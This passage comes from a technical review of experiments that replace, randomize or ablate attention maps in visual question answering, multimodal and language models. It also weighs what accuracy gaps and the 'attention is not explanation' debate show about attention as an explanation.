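| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

On VQA-CP v2, wrong cues helped as much as right ones. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant. On about 90% of questions, the version trained on relevant regions and each of the other versions were either both right or both wrong.

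Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularization: the extra training objective kept the models from fitting the training data too closely. Accuracy on the VQA-CP v2 training questions fell from 84.0% to between 70% and 76%. The models partly lost the association between questions and their usual answers, which helped when those patterns changed but hurt when they stayed the same. To test this explanation, they dropped the cues and added a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, including the correct one, toward zero. Applying the penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data raised accuracy on VQA-CP v2 to 48.9%, about what either method reached with human cues.

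The cues had some effect on which regions the models used. Models trained on relevant regions more often relied on a relevant region when they answered correctly, but this was true of only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's. On VQA v2, HINT lost 1 to 2 fewer points with relevant cues than with wrong ones, although SCR did equally well with random cues.

Regularization could explain gains from training on attention labels, so AiR-M's improvement would be stronger evidence for the value of accurate attention if a copy trained on random labels improved less. Regularization can't explain the oracle gap that Chen and colleagues measured, because they gave UpDown the ground-truth maps without changing any weights.

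Later work on guiding attention did include such a control. Le, Le and colleagues, in *Guiding Visual Question Answering with Attention Priors*, cite the finding by Shrestha and colleagues and compare their method with others on VQA v2, where forgetting common answers brings no advantage. They first train a separate network to match phrases in a question with regions of the image, without human annotations. The matches give a second attention map $\beta^*$, the prior, which they use to pretrain UpDown's attention and then blend with its learned map $\beta$:

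$$\beta' = \gamma\beta + (1-\gamma)\beta^*$$

The model learns to set $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, for each question and image. The blending continues at test time, whereas HINT and SCR apply only during training.

A prior learned without human annotations raised UpDown's accuracy from 63.3% to 64.3%. A uniform prior raised it to 63.7% and a random prior to 63.6%, so 30% to 40% of the gain did not depend on the prior pointing to the right regions. The rest apparently did, although differences of a few tenths of a point could partly reflect chance variation between training runs. A prior from a network trained on human annotations gave 64.0%.

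The prior helped only when combined with learned attention. When Le and colleagues used it alone, accuracy fell to 60.0%, 3.3 points below ordinary UpDown. On GQA, the full method raised UpDown's accuracy by 2.2 points, from 61.6% to 63.8%. The share of attention on the relevant objects, measured over the model's ten most heavily weighted regions, rose only from 35.35% to 36.53%.

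## What happens when attention is replaced in current multimodal and language models?

In recent multimodal models, replacing the attention maps of selected heads often changes accuracy by only a point or two, but replacing the maps of every head in the same layers can cut accuracy by more than half. A claim that random attention works as well as learned attention therefore means little unless we know which maps were replaced.

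The experiments below use open models because overwriting attention requires access to a model's internal computations. These models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial models may respond differently.

### What the experimenter has to choose

A multimodal transformer turns the image into tokens and puts them in the same sequence as the words. It computes many more attention maps than UpDown, so the experimenter has to decide which maps to replace, by layer, head and token.

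The choice of which tokens' attention to replace matters because the answer can draw on the image indirectly. Suppose the question is about the color of a bottle cap, and the experimenter randomizes only the answer tokens' attention to the image. An earlier layer may already have copied the color from the right part of the image into the representation of the word "cap" in the question, where the answer tokens can still access it. Accuracy could stay the same even though the model needed learned attention to find the cap.

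The choice of layers raises a similar problem. If the words receive the necessary information from the image in the first half of the network, randomizing their attention in the second half comes too late to matter.

The experimenter also has to decide whether the image as a whole should keep its share of the weight. Let $m$ be the total weight that an answer token gives to the image, with the rest going to text. To change only where in the image the token attends, the experimenter takes a substitute map $\beta$ over the image tokens, whose weights sum to one, and sets

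$$\alpha'_j = m\,\beta_j$$

for each image token $j$. The weights on the text stay as they were. Many experiments instead multiply some weights by a factor and rescale the whole map so that it again sums to one. If the factor is $\gamma$ for every image token, the image's new share is

$$m' = \frac{\gamma m}{\gamma m + 1 - m}$$

For example, doubling the attention weights on an image that has 20% of the total raises its share to 33% and lowers the text's share from 80% to 67%. If the answer changes, the cause may be the reduced attention to the question.

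### Concentrated attention in random places

One experiment in *Beyond Visual Memory* avoids that last problem by keeping the image's share of attention fixed. The models studied produce their hidden reasoning vectors, called latent tokens, between two special markers. In some of these models, attention to the image is much more concentrated while they produce latent tokens than while they write the answer. The difference in entropy peaked at 1.90 to 2.43 in decoder layers 25 to 27. If the researchers used natural logarithms, attention was effectively spread over 7 to 11 times fewer image tokens during the latent stage.

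To test whether this concentrated attention helps, they blocked the latent tokens and markers so that the model answered directly. They then replaced the answer tokens' attention to the image, but only in the layers where the entropy difference was largest. The replacement was the model's own attention map from the latent stage (a transplant), an entropy-matched random map, or an oracle map on the image patches that contain the target object.

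The test used questions from V\*, a benchmark about small details in images, that the model answered correctly only with latent tokens. The table shows the share of these questions that the model answered correctly after each replacement, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. MVH is a training method developed for the study, in a supervised version (SFT) and one refined by reinforcement learning (RL). ILVR is an earlier method.

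| Model | Questions | Transplant | Entropy-matched random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% (33–62) | 42% (28–56) | 60% (46–73) |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% (17–61) | 33% (13–56) | 56% (33–78) |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% (26–47) | 33% (23–44) | 49% (38–60) |

The transplant beats random attention by one or two questions per model, and all three 95% intervals for the difference include zero (for example, −6 to +16 points for MVH-SFT). The samples are too small to show that the two are equally good, but the experiment gives no good evidence that the latent stage helps by attending to the right places.

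Without any replacement, the score on these questions is zero because the researchers selected questions that the model gets wrong without latent tokens. A change to the model can therefore only raise the score. *Beyond Visual Memory* concludes from the transplant results, whose intervals all lie above zero, that changing the attention map causally affects the answers. This is right, but the results are weak evidence that the change is an improvement. If an edit made the model choose at random among the three other options of a four-option question, it would "recover" a third of the answers. The model was probably also close to answering many of these questions correctly, since it could answer them under slightly different conditions.

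The reported figures cover only the model's errors, but a fairer measure would also include the correct answers that the edit spoils. Suppose a model without latent tokens gets 160 of 200 questions right. If the edit corrects 40% of the 40 errors and spoils 10% of the 160 correct answers, it gains 16 answers and loses 16, so overall accuracy doesn't change. A random map with its weight spread widely would also be a useful control, because it would show whether concentrating the weight helps or whether any disturbance has the same effect.

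Oracle attention recovered 15 to 22 points more than random attention, which suggests that where attention goes matters when the attention map is accurate enough. But 40% to 51% of the questions stayed wrong even with oracle attention, whereas keeping the two markers and removing only the latent tokens between them recovered every such question on V\* for all three models. So the markers must do more than direct the answer's attention in a few late layers.

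The study counts only 18, 7 and 48 questions for the marker test on the same three models, so the two tests probably selected their questions differently. The researchers describe these three models as the ones with clearly concentrated attention, yet a fourth, ILVR-Stage2, had an entropy difference of 2.36, larger than ILVR-Stage1's.

### Noise in selected heads

Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) reached a far stronger conclusion in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, that much of the computation behind visual attention is redundant. They replaced attention scores in several models with Gaussian noise, using the same noise in all the selected layers and heads, and performance usually stayed the same or improved.

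The table gives accuracy with learned attention, then with noise. The benchmarks include tests of object presence (POPE), everyday scenes (RealWorldQA), academic subjects (MMMU) and mathematics (MathVista).

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.1 → 87.4 | 86.5 → 87.5 | 74.4 → 75.0 | 86.2 → 87.3 |
| RealWorldQA | 59.4 → 60.5 | 65.8 → 66.5 | 47.7 → 47.6 | 56.7 → 59.1 |
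| 3DSRBench | 53.5 → 53.9 | 55.6 → 56.6 | 47.5 → 48.8 | 55.5 → 56.7 |
| MMMU | 47.8 → 48.3 | 51.8 → 51.8 | 34.1 → 35.2 | 41.5 → 41.0 |
| VMC-Bench | 72.3 → 72.7 | 74.3 → 74.8 | 48.7 → 50.7 | 66.8 → 67.8 |
| HallusionBench | 67.0 → 69.1 | 69.2 → 70.4 | 41.6 → 42.7 | 46.9 → 47.0 |
| MathVista | 61.5 → 61.6 | 63.3 → 62.9 | 21.9 → 22.9 | 63.7 → 64.3 |

Models scored higher with noise in 24 of the 28 comparisons, and the average gain over all 28 was 0.8 points. Many of the differences are tiny. On MathVista, where Xi and colleagues used 1,000 questions, the smallest model answered just one more question correctly with noise.

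Most heads kept their learned attention in these tests. Xi and colleagues replaced heads in layers 1 to 27 of both Qwen models, but only in layers 18 to 23 of LLaVA-1.5 and layers 21 to 27 of LLaVA-OneVision. Within each layer, they ranked the heads by how much weight they give to text and replaced a band from the middle of the ranking. Judging by the matching scores in their other tests, the band covered 30% of the heads in each of these layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision, and 60% in LLaVA-1.5. The share of all heads replaced would then be about 29% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8% in LLaVA-OneVision and 11% in LLaVA-1.5.

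Xi and colleagues chose the layers and heads by testing several options on VMC-Bench, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets. The next table shows the accuracy for each band of heads they tried, with the layers fixed. The heads at the start of the ranking give the most weight to text.

| Heads replaced with noise | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
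| None | 74.3 | 48.7 | 66.8 |
| 0–30% | 70.4 | 46.8 | 47.3 |
| 30–60% | 74.8 | 49.9 | 67.8 |
| 60–90% | 74.1 | 48.9 | 67.8 |
| 20–80% | 73.9 | 50.7 | 66.3 |
| All | 71.0 | 47.1 | 30.1 |

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, only one of the five bands improved on learned attention, and Xi and colleagues used that band for their main results. Trying several settings and keeping the best tends to produce a small gain by chance. VMC-Bench also includes questions from RealWorldQA, MMMU and MathVista, so the choice of settings may have fit noise in four of the seven benchmarks.

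Selection can't fully explain these results, though, because the models also scored higher with noise in all 12 comparisons on the three other benchmarks (POPE, 3DSRBench and HallusionBench), by about a point on average. It is fairly safe to conclude that these models don't need the learned scores in the selected heads. It is less clear whether noise makes them better at using the image. For example, POPE consists of yes-or-no questions, so a slight change in a model's tendency to answer "yes" could raise its score.

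The LLaVA-OneVision results show why the conclusion can't be extended to the other heads. Replacing attention with noise in either the 30–60% or the 60–90% band of heads raised accuracy by about 1 point, while doing so in the 0–30% band lowered it by 19.5 points. If these effects added up, replacing all three bands would lower accuracy by about 17.5 points. Replacing every head lowered it by 36.7. Either heads in different bands can compensate for each other, or the last 10% of heads, which Xi and colleagues never replaced separately, are very important.

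Early layers were also far more sensitive to replacement than late ones. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing attention with noise in the chosen heads of layers 18 to 23 raised accuracy on VMC-Bench by 2 points, while doing so in the same share of heads in layers 2 to 7 lowered it from 48.7% to 36.3%. Xi and colleagues take the lack of harm in late layers as further evidence that attention there is redundant. But the model may have needed learned attention in early layers to move information from the image to the words, and may have mostly finished doing so by layer 18.

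The best evidence for redundancy comes from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost only 3.4 points when Xi and colleagues replaced all heads in layers 1 to 27 with noise. However, the drop is so small that the noise probably did not replace whole attention maps. The model still answered 92% of the questions from TextVQA, which are about text in photographs. That seems unlikely if its words had attended at random to the image and to each other in all those layers.

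The noise may have replaced only the attention between image tokens. Xi and colleagues also tested substituting the attention map from the model's image encoder, which contains weights only for pairs of image patches. The image comes before the question in these models, and a token can't attend to later ones, so attention between image tokens doesn't depend on the question. If the noise replaced only this attention, the question and answer tokens could still use learned attention to find the relevant parts of the image.

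Xi and colleagues also tried weighting each image patch by its visual complexity, measured from edges and variation in brightness. This did slightly better than noise, scoring higher in 21 of 28 comparisons and by about half a point on average across all 28. Which patches get more weight therefore seems to make some difference, even in the heads they selected.

### Changing the image's share of attention

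An experimenter can also scale parts of an attention map up or down instead of replacing it completely. *GEASS* (Li and Zhang, 2026) used this method to study how a model is affected by reading its own description of a photograph before answering a question. The description helped on questions about the whole scene but hurt on questions about small objects. In a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained to reason in writing, accuracy on questions about small objects fell from 68.0% to 58.4%.

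The description drew attention away from the image. In the ordinary version of the model, the image's share of the answer token's attention fell from 58.0% to 43.5% in the upper layers, while the description received 26.1%. Li and Zhang then scaled attention back toward the image and away from the description. Accuracy on questions about small objects rose as they increased this scaling, until it had recovered much of the loss.

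The intervention that Li and Zhang call an oracle increases the weight of the image as a whole. Unlike ground-truth attention, it gives the model no information about which region matters. The experiment shows that the balance of attention between image and description affects the answers, but not whether the model benefits from attending more to the image or less to a distracting description. Moving the description's weight to the question instead of the image would help separate these two explanations.

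As Li and Zhang reduced the weight on the description, accuracy on questions about the whole scene barely changed, even though the description had been useful for those questions. The question tokens may already have incorporated the description's content in earlier layers or steps, which the edit did not change.

Sengupta, Moradinasab and colleagues (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Count?*, came closer to ground-truth attention. They asked models to count up to 50 simple shapes on patterned backgrounds, and also objects in photographs. They used a separate segmentation model to mark the objects, then doubled the attention weights on image tokens that contained objects, halved the weights on the background, and rescaled each map to sum to one. If the objects had 20% of the image's attention before this edit, they would have 50% afterwards.

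They made the edit in the early, middle or late layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and Kimi-VL-A3B. For comparison, they also changed the weight of the whole image in all layers, without regard to the objects. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct counts.

| Edit | Qwen, shapes | Kimi, shapes | Qwen, photographs | Kimi, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 32 | 22 | 16 |
| Objects emphasized, early layers | 36 | 29 | 20 | 18 |
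| Objects emphasized, middle layers | 10 | 24 | 12 | 16 |
| Objects emphasized, late layers | 35 | 30 | 26 | 14 |
| Whole image doubled | 7 | 16 | 23 | 20 |
| Whole image halved | 10 | 20 | 12 | 14 |
| Text reduced to almost nothing | 0 | 2 | 0 | 20 |

Emphasizing the right objects in the middle layers cut Qwen's accuracy on shapes by more than two thirds. Qwen's middle group contained about twice as many layers as the early or late group, so this edit also changed more layers. But Kimi's three groups were equal in size, and its accuracy on shapes also fell most when the edit was to the middle group.

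Doubling or halving the attention weights on the whole image harmed Qwen's counts of shapes about as much as emphasizing the objects in the middle layers did. Emphasizing the objects also changes the image's total share of attention, so the harm may come from upsetting the balance between image and text. An edit that kept this total fixed, as in *Beyond Visual Memory*, would show whether emphasizing the objects is itself harmful.

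The results of Sengupta and colleagues offer little support for their conclusion that information about object locations is the critical factor in a reliable edit. Emphasizing the objects lowered Kimi's accuracy on shapes whichever group of layers was edited, and Qwen's best score on shapes, 37%, came from an edit that ignored object locations. The gains on photographs are also uncertain. The reported percentages fit a sample of about 50 photographs, in which case Qwen's rise from 22% to 26% would be two more photographs answered correctly.

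Accurate attention may also be of limited use for counting because attention weights sum to one. If ten identical circles share the weight equally, the weighted sum is the same as for five. To count them, the model needs information that distinguishes the circles, such as their positions, and giving all of them more weight doesn't provide it.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Models trained to reason in writing may be much more sensitive to random attention. Xi and colleagues tested several such models, all derived from Qwen2.5-VL, with noise in layers 1 to 27. The table compares them with ordinary Qwen models on VMC-Bench. "Best partial replacement" is the highest score among the four bands that left some heads unchanged.

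| Model | Trained to reason in writing | Best partial replacement | All heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | no | 74.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | no | 82.9% | 79.1% |
| MM-Eureka-7B | yes | 62.7% | 15.1% |
| MM-Eureka-32B | yes | 72.7% | 16.1% |
| Orsta-7B | yes | 60.4% | 8.7% |
| Ocean-R1-7B | yes | 63.9% | 8.6% |

The ordinary models lost about 4 points between the two conditions, while the reasoning models lost 47 to 57. An obvious explanation is that errors accumulate over a long text, since each new token depends on the earlier ones. If noise gave every token a 0.5% chance of derailing the reasoning, a one-token answer would avoid this 99.5% of the time, but a 200-token chain would avoid it only 37% of the time.

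Part of the collapse probably comes from the answer format. Xi and colleagues told the reasoning models to put their final answer between special tags and looked for it only there. Scores below 10% are worse than guessing on four-option multiple-choice questions, which suggests that many outputs contained no readable answer. Another Qwen variant in the same test scored below 1% with every band of heads, so the table measures more than visual reasoning. Xi and colleagues also give no scores for the reasoning models with learned attention, so it is unclear whether the partial replacements lowered their scores.

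An oracle test is harder to design for written reasoning, because there is rarely a single right place to attend. Take the problem "Anna has 3 apples, buys 5 more and gives 2 away." A model might write "3 + 5 = 8" and then "8 − 2 = 6". To produce the 6, it could attend either to the 8 and the 2 in its second step or to all three numbers in the problem. It could also attend to the equals sign, if earlier layers had already stored the result there. A token's vector holds information from earlier tokens as well as its own content, so the word at a given position doesn't reliably show what information the model can get from it.

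The number of attention maps is another obstacle. A model with 30 layers of 30 heads computes 900 maps for each token, or 900,000 for a chain of 1,000 tokens. Annotators can mark which sentences of a text support an answer, but they can't specify what each head should attend to at each step. Some heads serve purposes other than finding evidence, such as keeping track of the previous word. Forcing these heads to attend to the supporting sentences would disrupt the model even if the annotators had marked the correct sentences.

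Synthetic tasks solve only part of this problem. In Dong and colleagues' retrieval task, the experimenter knows which key-value pair is relevant. But the solution they found depends on a first-layer head that attends to the previous token. An oracle map pointing this head at the right value would destroy its contribution, so the experimenter needs to know how the model solves the task before deciding what perfect attention would be for each head.

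A task can also have several solutions that use attention quite differently. To check whether a string of parentheses is balanced, it seems natural for each closing parenthesis to attend to the opening one it matches. A transformer can instead have every token attend equally to itself and all earlier tokens, with value vectors that encode an opening parenthesis as +1 and a closing one as −1. The weighted sum at each position is then the average of the values so far. The string is balanced if this average never falls below zero and ends at exactly zero. For "())(", the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0, so the error shows up as the negative value at the third position.

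In this solution, the correct attention is uniform, and replacing it with a map that points to the matching parentheses would make the model fail. This may help explain why Dong and colleagues' model with fixed random maps checked parentheses as accurately as an ordinary transformer, although its maps were not uniform.

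## What do the accuracy gaps say about attention as an explanation?

The gaps can show that a model's answers depend on its attention maps, and that better maps would raise its accuracy. When people present an attention map as an explanation, they usually mean that it reveals what the model used to reach a particular answer, which the gaps can't show.

The table separates four claims, from the weakest to the strongest, and gives the evidence that each gap provides.

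| Claim | Random gap | Oracle gap |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers depend on its attention maps | A clear fall supports this | A clear rise supports this |
| Better maps would raise accuracy | No evidence | A rise supports this, if the maps don't reveal the answers |
| The map for one answer shows what the model used to reach it | Not enough, because the gap is an average | No evidence, because the model did not use the oracle map |
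| The map explains the model's reasoning | No evidence | No evidence |

UpDown's two accuracy gaps support the first two claims, but Xi and colleagues' tests give no sign that answers depended on the attention maps of the heads they selected for noise.

### From an average to a single answer

An accuracy gap is the share of questions that go from right to wrong, minus the share that go from wrong to right. Suppose UpDown started at 51.31%, and Chen and colleagues gave it one random map per question. If no wrong answer became right, a fall of 7.39 points means that random maps overturned 14% of the correct answers. They could also have overturned every correct answer if 43.92% of the questions went from wrong to right. That extreme is unrealistic, but anything in between fits the same gap. So we can't tell from the gap whether a particular correct answer depended on its map.

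Results for each question would show which answers changed. Even then, an answer can depend on the map without depending mainly on the region with the most weight. Take an image with three regions that have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and assume that they would produce margins of +0.5, +4 and −1 if each had all the weight. As before, the model is right when the margin is positive. The margin is

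$$0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.3 \times 4 - 0.1 \times 1 = 0.3 + 1.2 - 0.1 = 1.4$$

The attention map highlights the first region, but the second contributes four times as much, so it would be wrong to take the first region as the reason for the answer. The answer still depends on the map, because one of the six ways to arrange these weights makes the margin negative.

Even an attention map that correctly showed what the model used would not show how the model used it. Equal weight on the jeans, the girl and the bag fits equally well whether the question is if the bag is to the girl's left, if it is to her right, or if it matches her jeans. To explain the reasoning, we would need to know how later layers combine the three objects, and neither accuracy gap measures that.

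### Can a different map give the same prediction?

Before Chen and colleagues ran their test, researchers had argued about whether attention explains a model's individual predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights are a faithful explanation, meaning that they reflect why the model made its prediction. They reasoned that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither condition held consistently in the recurrent networks they tested on text classification, question answering and natural language inference.

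They measured each word's importance in two ways. The first used gradients, which give the effect of a very small change to a word while the attention map stays fixed. The second removed a word and recorded how much the prediction changed. They compared both measures with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The table gives averages, with a range where the two classes differed.

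| Dataset | Recurrent network, gradients | Recurrent network, removal | Word-by-word network, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Anemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI (two supporting facts) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |

The last column comes from a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention averages the results. Its weights agree with the gradients much better, probably because a recurrent network mixes neighboring words before it applies attention. Each word's vector then also carries information from the rest of the text, so a high weight on it doesn't mean the word itself mattered most. UpDown is more like the simpler network, since its detector supplies a separate vector for each region. Its attention maps may therefore be more faithful than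 those of recurrent text models, but the replacement test doesn't measure this.

To see whether different weights change the prediction, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the learned weights. In one negative film review, the learned map highlighted "waste". Shuffling its weights moved the model's output by a median of only 0.006, on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They then searched for the most different map that would leave the prediction almost unchanged:

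$$\max_{\alpha'}\ \text{JSD}(\alpha, \alpha') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha), \hat{y}(\alpha')\big) \le \epsilon$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much two attention maps differ. It is 0 for identical maps and about 0.69 for maps that put weight on entirely different words. The total variation distance (TVD) measures how much the prediction changed. With two classes, it is the change in the probability of either class. For the film review, a map that highlighted "was" instead of "waste" gave the same output, 0.01.

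Such maps are easy to find when a model has only one output. In these classifiers the prediction is $\sigma(\sum_t \alpha_t s_t)$, where $s_t$ is a single number for the word at position $t$. To keep the prediction the same, a substitute map must preserve both the sum of the weights and the weighted sum of the $s_t$. The average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so these two constraints leave 177 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the prediction. This flexibility is why Wiegreffe and Pinter were not surprised that the search succeeded.

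### Does the other map have to come from a trained model?

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that Jain and Wallace had found other attention maps but no model that would produce them. The part of the network that computes the attention weights trains together with the layers that use them, but Jain and Wallace disconnected that part and searched for a new map for each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention is one explanation of a prediction, not the only one, so finding another doesn't refute it.

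This second argument works only for a modest sense of "explanation". The film-review model did draw heavily on the vector at "waste", but it could have reached the same output from the vector at "was", perhaps because both vectors carried the negative tone of the review. A learned map can accurately record which vectors went into the sum and still explain poorly why the model classified the review as negative.

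Wiegreffe and Pinter tested the objection about learnability by training adversary models. Each adversary learned from a whole dataset to match an ordinary model's predictions while making its attention differ from that model's. They found such adversaries for two-class tasks, but the adversaries' attention maps differed less from the originals than the maps Jain and Wallace had found for each text separately.

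They also retrained the ordinary model from eight random starting points to see how much its attention maps vary by chance. The maps varied surprisingly little on SST, but on hospital records of patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's very different maps looked less remarkable.

Finally, they gave the adversaries' maps to the word-by-word model that had done well with maps from the recurrent model. The scores are F1.

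| Source of the attention map | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Ordinary recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On both sets of reviews, the adversary's maps performed worse than weighting every word equally. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that these maps are not equivalent to the learned ones. But on the anemia dataset, the adversary's maps worked as well as the learned ones, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every dataset.

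The test shows that the learned maps highlight words that are informative for a second model. It doesn't show that the recurrent model relied on those words, so it doesn't measure faithfulness. Maps drawn by human experts might do equally well, even though the recurrent model had never used them.

Later work found that whether attention can serve as an explanation depends on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to train adversaries for classification, question answering and inference, but the method didn't produce different attention maps for the last two. This fits the results of Vashishth and colleagues, whose models lost far more accuracy on question answering and inference than on classification when the learned weights were removed. Failing to find an adversary doesn't prove that none exists.

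*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that later papers also disagree, and that some conclude attention can explain predictions on certain tasks but not on others. It describes Wiegreffe and Pinter as taking a middle position, in which attention is not the "one true, faithful interpretation" of a prediction, but the experiments so far had not ruled it out as an explanation.

### When a drop measures disruption

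A drop in accuracy can overstate how much an attention map matters. Random and ground-truth maps can both produce an average of image features unlike any that UpDown's classifier received in training. The classifier may then fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it lacks the right information.

This disruption usually lowers accuracy, so it widens the gap between learned and random attention but narrows the gap between learned and ground-truth attention. A rise in accuracy with ground-truth maps is therefore safer evidence that answers depend on the map than a drop with random maps, as long as the ground-truth maps don't reveal the answers.

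Researchers who study single attention heads face the same difficulty. They often use ablation, which removes everything a head writes into the residual stream, whereas replacing its map changes only where the head reads from. The usual method sets the head's output to zero, a value that later layers may never have received in training. Mean ablation sets it to the head's average output instead. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, explain the difference by splitting the output of head $h$ on input $x$ into two parts:

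$$a_h(x) = \mu_h + \delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$ is the head's average output over many inputs and $\delta_h(x)$ is the part that varies with the input. Mean ablation removes only $\delta_h(x)$, while zero ablation removes both. If a head's output varies between 4 and 6 with a mean of 5, mean ablation never shifts it by more than 1, but zero ablation shifts it by at least 4. Zero ablation might therefore cause later layers that had adapted to a constant of about 5 to fail, even if they didn't use the variation.

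Park and colleagues looked for attention heads that become active when a language model learns to reason in writing. In two versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, they set groups of about 5 to 10 heads to zero. For comparison, they used heads from the model before it learned to reason and heads involved in answering trivia questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of competition mathematics problems.

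| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| Reasoning heads | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads from the earlier model | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing the trivia heads hurt mathematics performance far more than removing the reasoning heads. It also reduced the score on GPQA, a set of science questions, to zero. This looks like a general breakdown rather than the loss of a particular skill. In the larger model, AIME scores rose when either group was removed, so these results are weak evidence that the reasoning heads are responsible for its reasoning.

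The choice of ablation also changed the comparison. In a pilot on the smaller model, Park and colleagues used mean ablation on five reasoning heads and five heads from the earlier model. Ablating either group lowered the AMC score from about 60 to about 50. With zero ablation, the losses were 7.2 and 13.2 points. Park and colleagues preferred zero ablation partly because mean ablation hardly distinguished the groups, but the groups may have been about equally important. They appropriately treat a large drop under zero ablation only as a sign that the model needs the heads when nothing replaces them.

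As a stronger alternative, they cite optimal ablation, from work by Li and Janson in 2024. The experimenter replaces a head's output with whichever constant does the least harm on average:

$$c^* = \arg\min_{c}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\text{loss}(x \mid a_h = c)\right]$$

Zero and the average are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss than $c^*$ on the same data. Any harm that remains must come from losing the part that varies with the input, because no constant can replace that part.

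For UpDown, an attention map from another question about the same photograph would serve a similar purpose. The classifier would receive an average it could have received in normal use, and only the pairing of that average with the question would be new. Unfamiliar input would then be a less likely explanation for a drop in accuracy.

### When a small drop hides a real role

The opposite error is also possible, since later layers can compensate for a damaged head, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose one head adds 2 to the score for the right answer and a later head adds 1, for a total of 3. When the experimenter removes the first head, the later head's input changes, and it adds 2.5 instead of 1. The total falls by only 0.5, although the first head normally contributes 2. To measure the first head's direct contribution, the experimenter can hold the later head's output at 1, so that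 removing the first head lowers the total by 2.

Self-repair may partly explain why Garg and Beck's small transformers still worked after losing heads in a single layer, and why LLaVA-OneVision did much worse when Xi and colleagues replaced every head instead of one band. UpDown has no later attention maps that could adjust, so this kind of self-repair can't have reduced its random gap.

When a model writes out its reasoning, the written text can make an attention head seem less important than it is. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, studied four models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Once a model had written out its reasoning, it typically predicted the final answer with more than 99% confidence, because the reasoning already stated that answer. Disrupting attention only while the model writes its final answer could therefore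 have little effect, even if the model had needed attention to work out the answer.

Mishra removed the heads that seemed least important, judging importance either by the final answer or by the written reasoning. In the two smaller models, judging by the final answer gave accuracy 27.6 and 32.2 points lower than judging by the written reasoning. The results for the two larger models varied too much to show whether the choice mattered.

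Mishra also found that removing 100 neurons together usually made a model's predictions worse, even though the estimated effects of removing them one at a time summed to a slight improvement in all 50 groups tested. Mishra attributes this mismatch to effects that cancel out, which is different from self-repair. But the approximation used to estimate the single-neuron effects was not very accurate, so part of the mismatch could be measurement error.

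### What controls show about single heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked how much ablation results for GPT-2 small depend on details of the experiment. The first problem was that existing code meant to set one head to zero acted after the attention block had already mixed its heads, so it erased an arbitrary part of their combined output. Across all 144 heads, the effects measured with this code had almost no correlation with those from a corrected version (0.057), and the two versions had no head in common among their five most important.

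With the corrected code, Huang looked for heads that help the model continue a repeated sequence. The input was four words followed by the first three again, and the model had to produce the fourth. Accuracy was 99.5%, which left little room to detect small changes in confidence, so Huang measured the log probability of the right word.

Huang chose the five most important heads on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log probability by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. For 1,000 randomly chosen sets of five heads, the average was 0.029, and no set matched the chosen heads. Sets drawn from the same layers did no better, so the layers alone don't explain the effect.

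The same heads may have mattered for other tasks. When Huang subtracted their effect on simple arithmetic, the difference was 0.139. Random sets of heads mostly gave differences between −0.130 and 0.163, and about 8% did at least as well. In a larger run the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. Huang concludes that removing the heads has a real effect, but not that GPT-2 uses them specifically for copying, let alone that the experiment shows how it copies. Accuracy gaps have the same limitation, since a model can depend on its attention maps in ways unrelated to the reasoning being studied.

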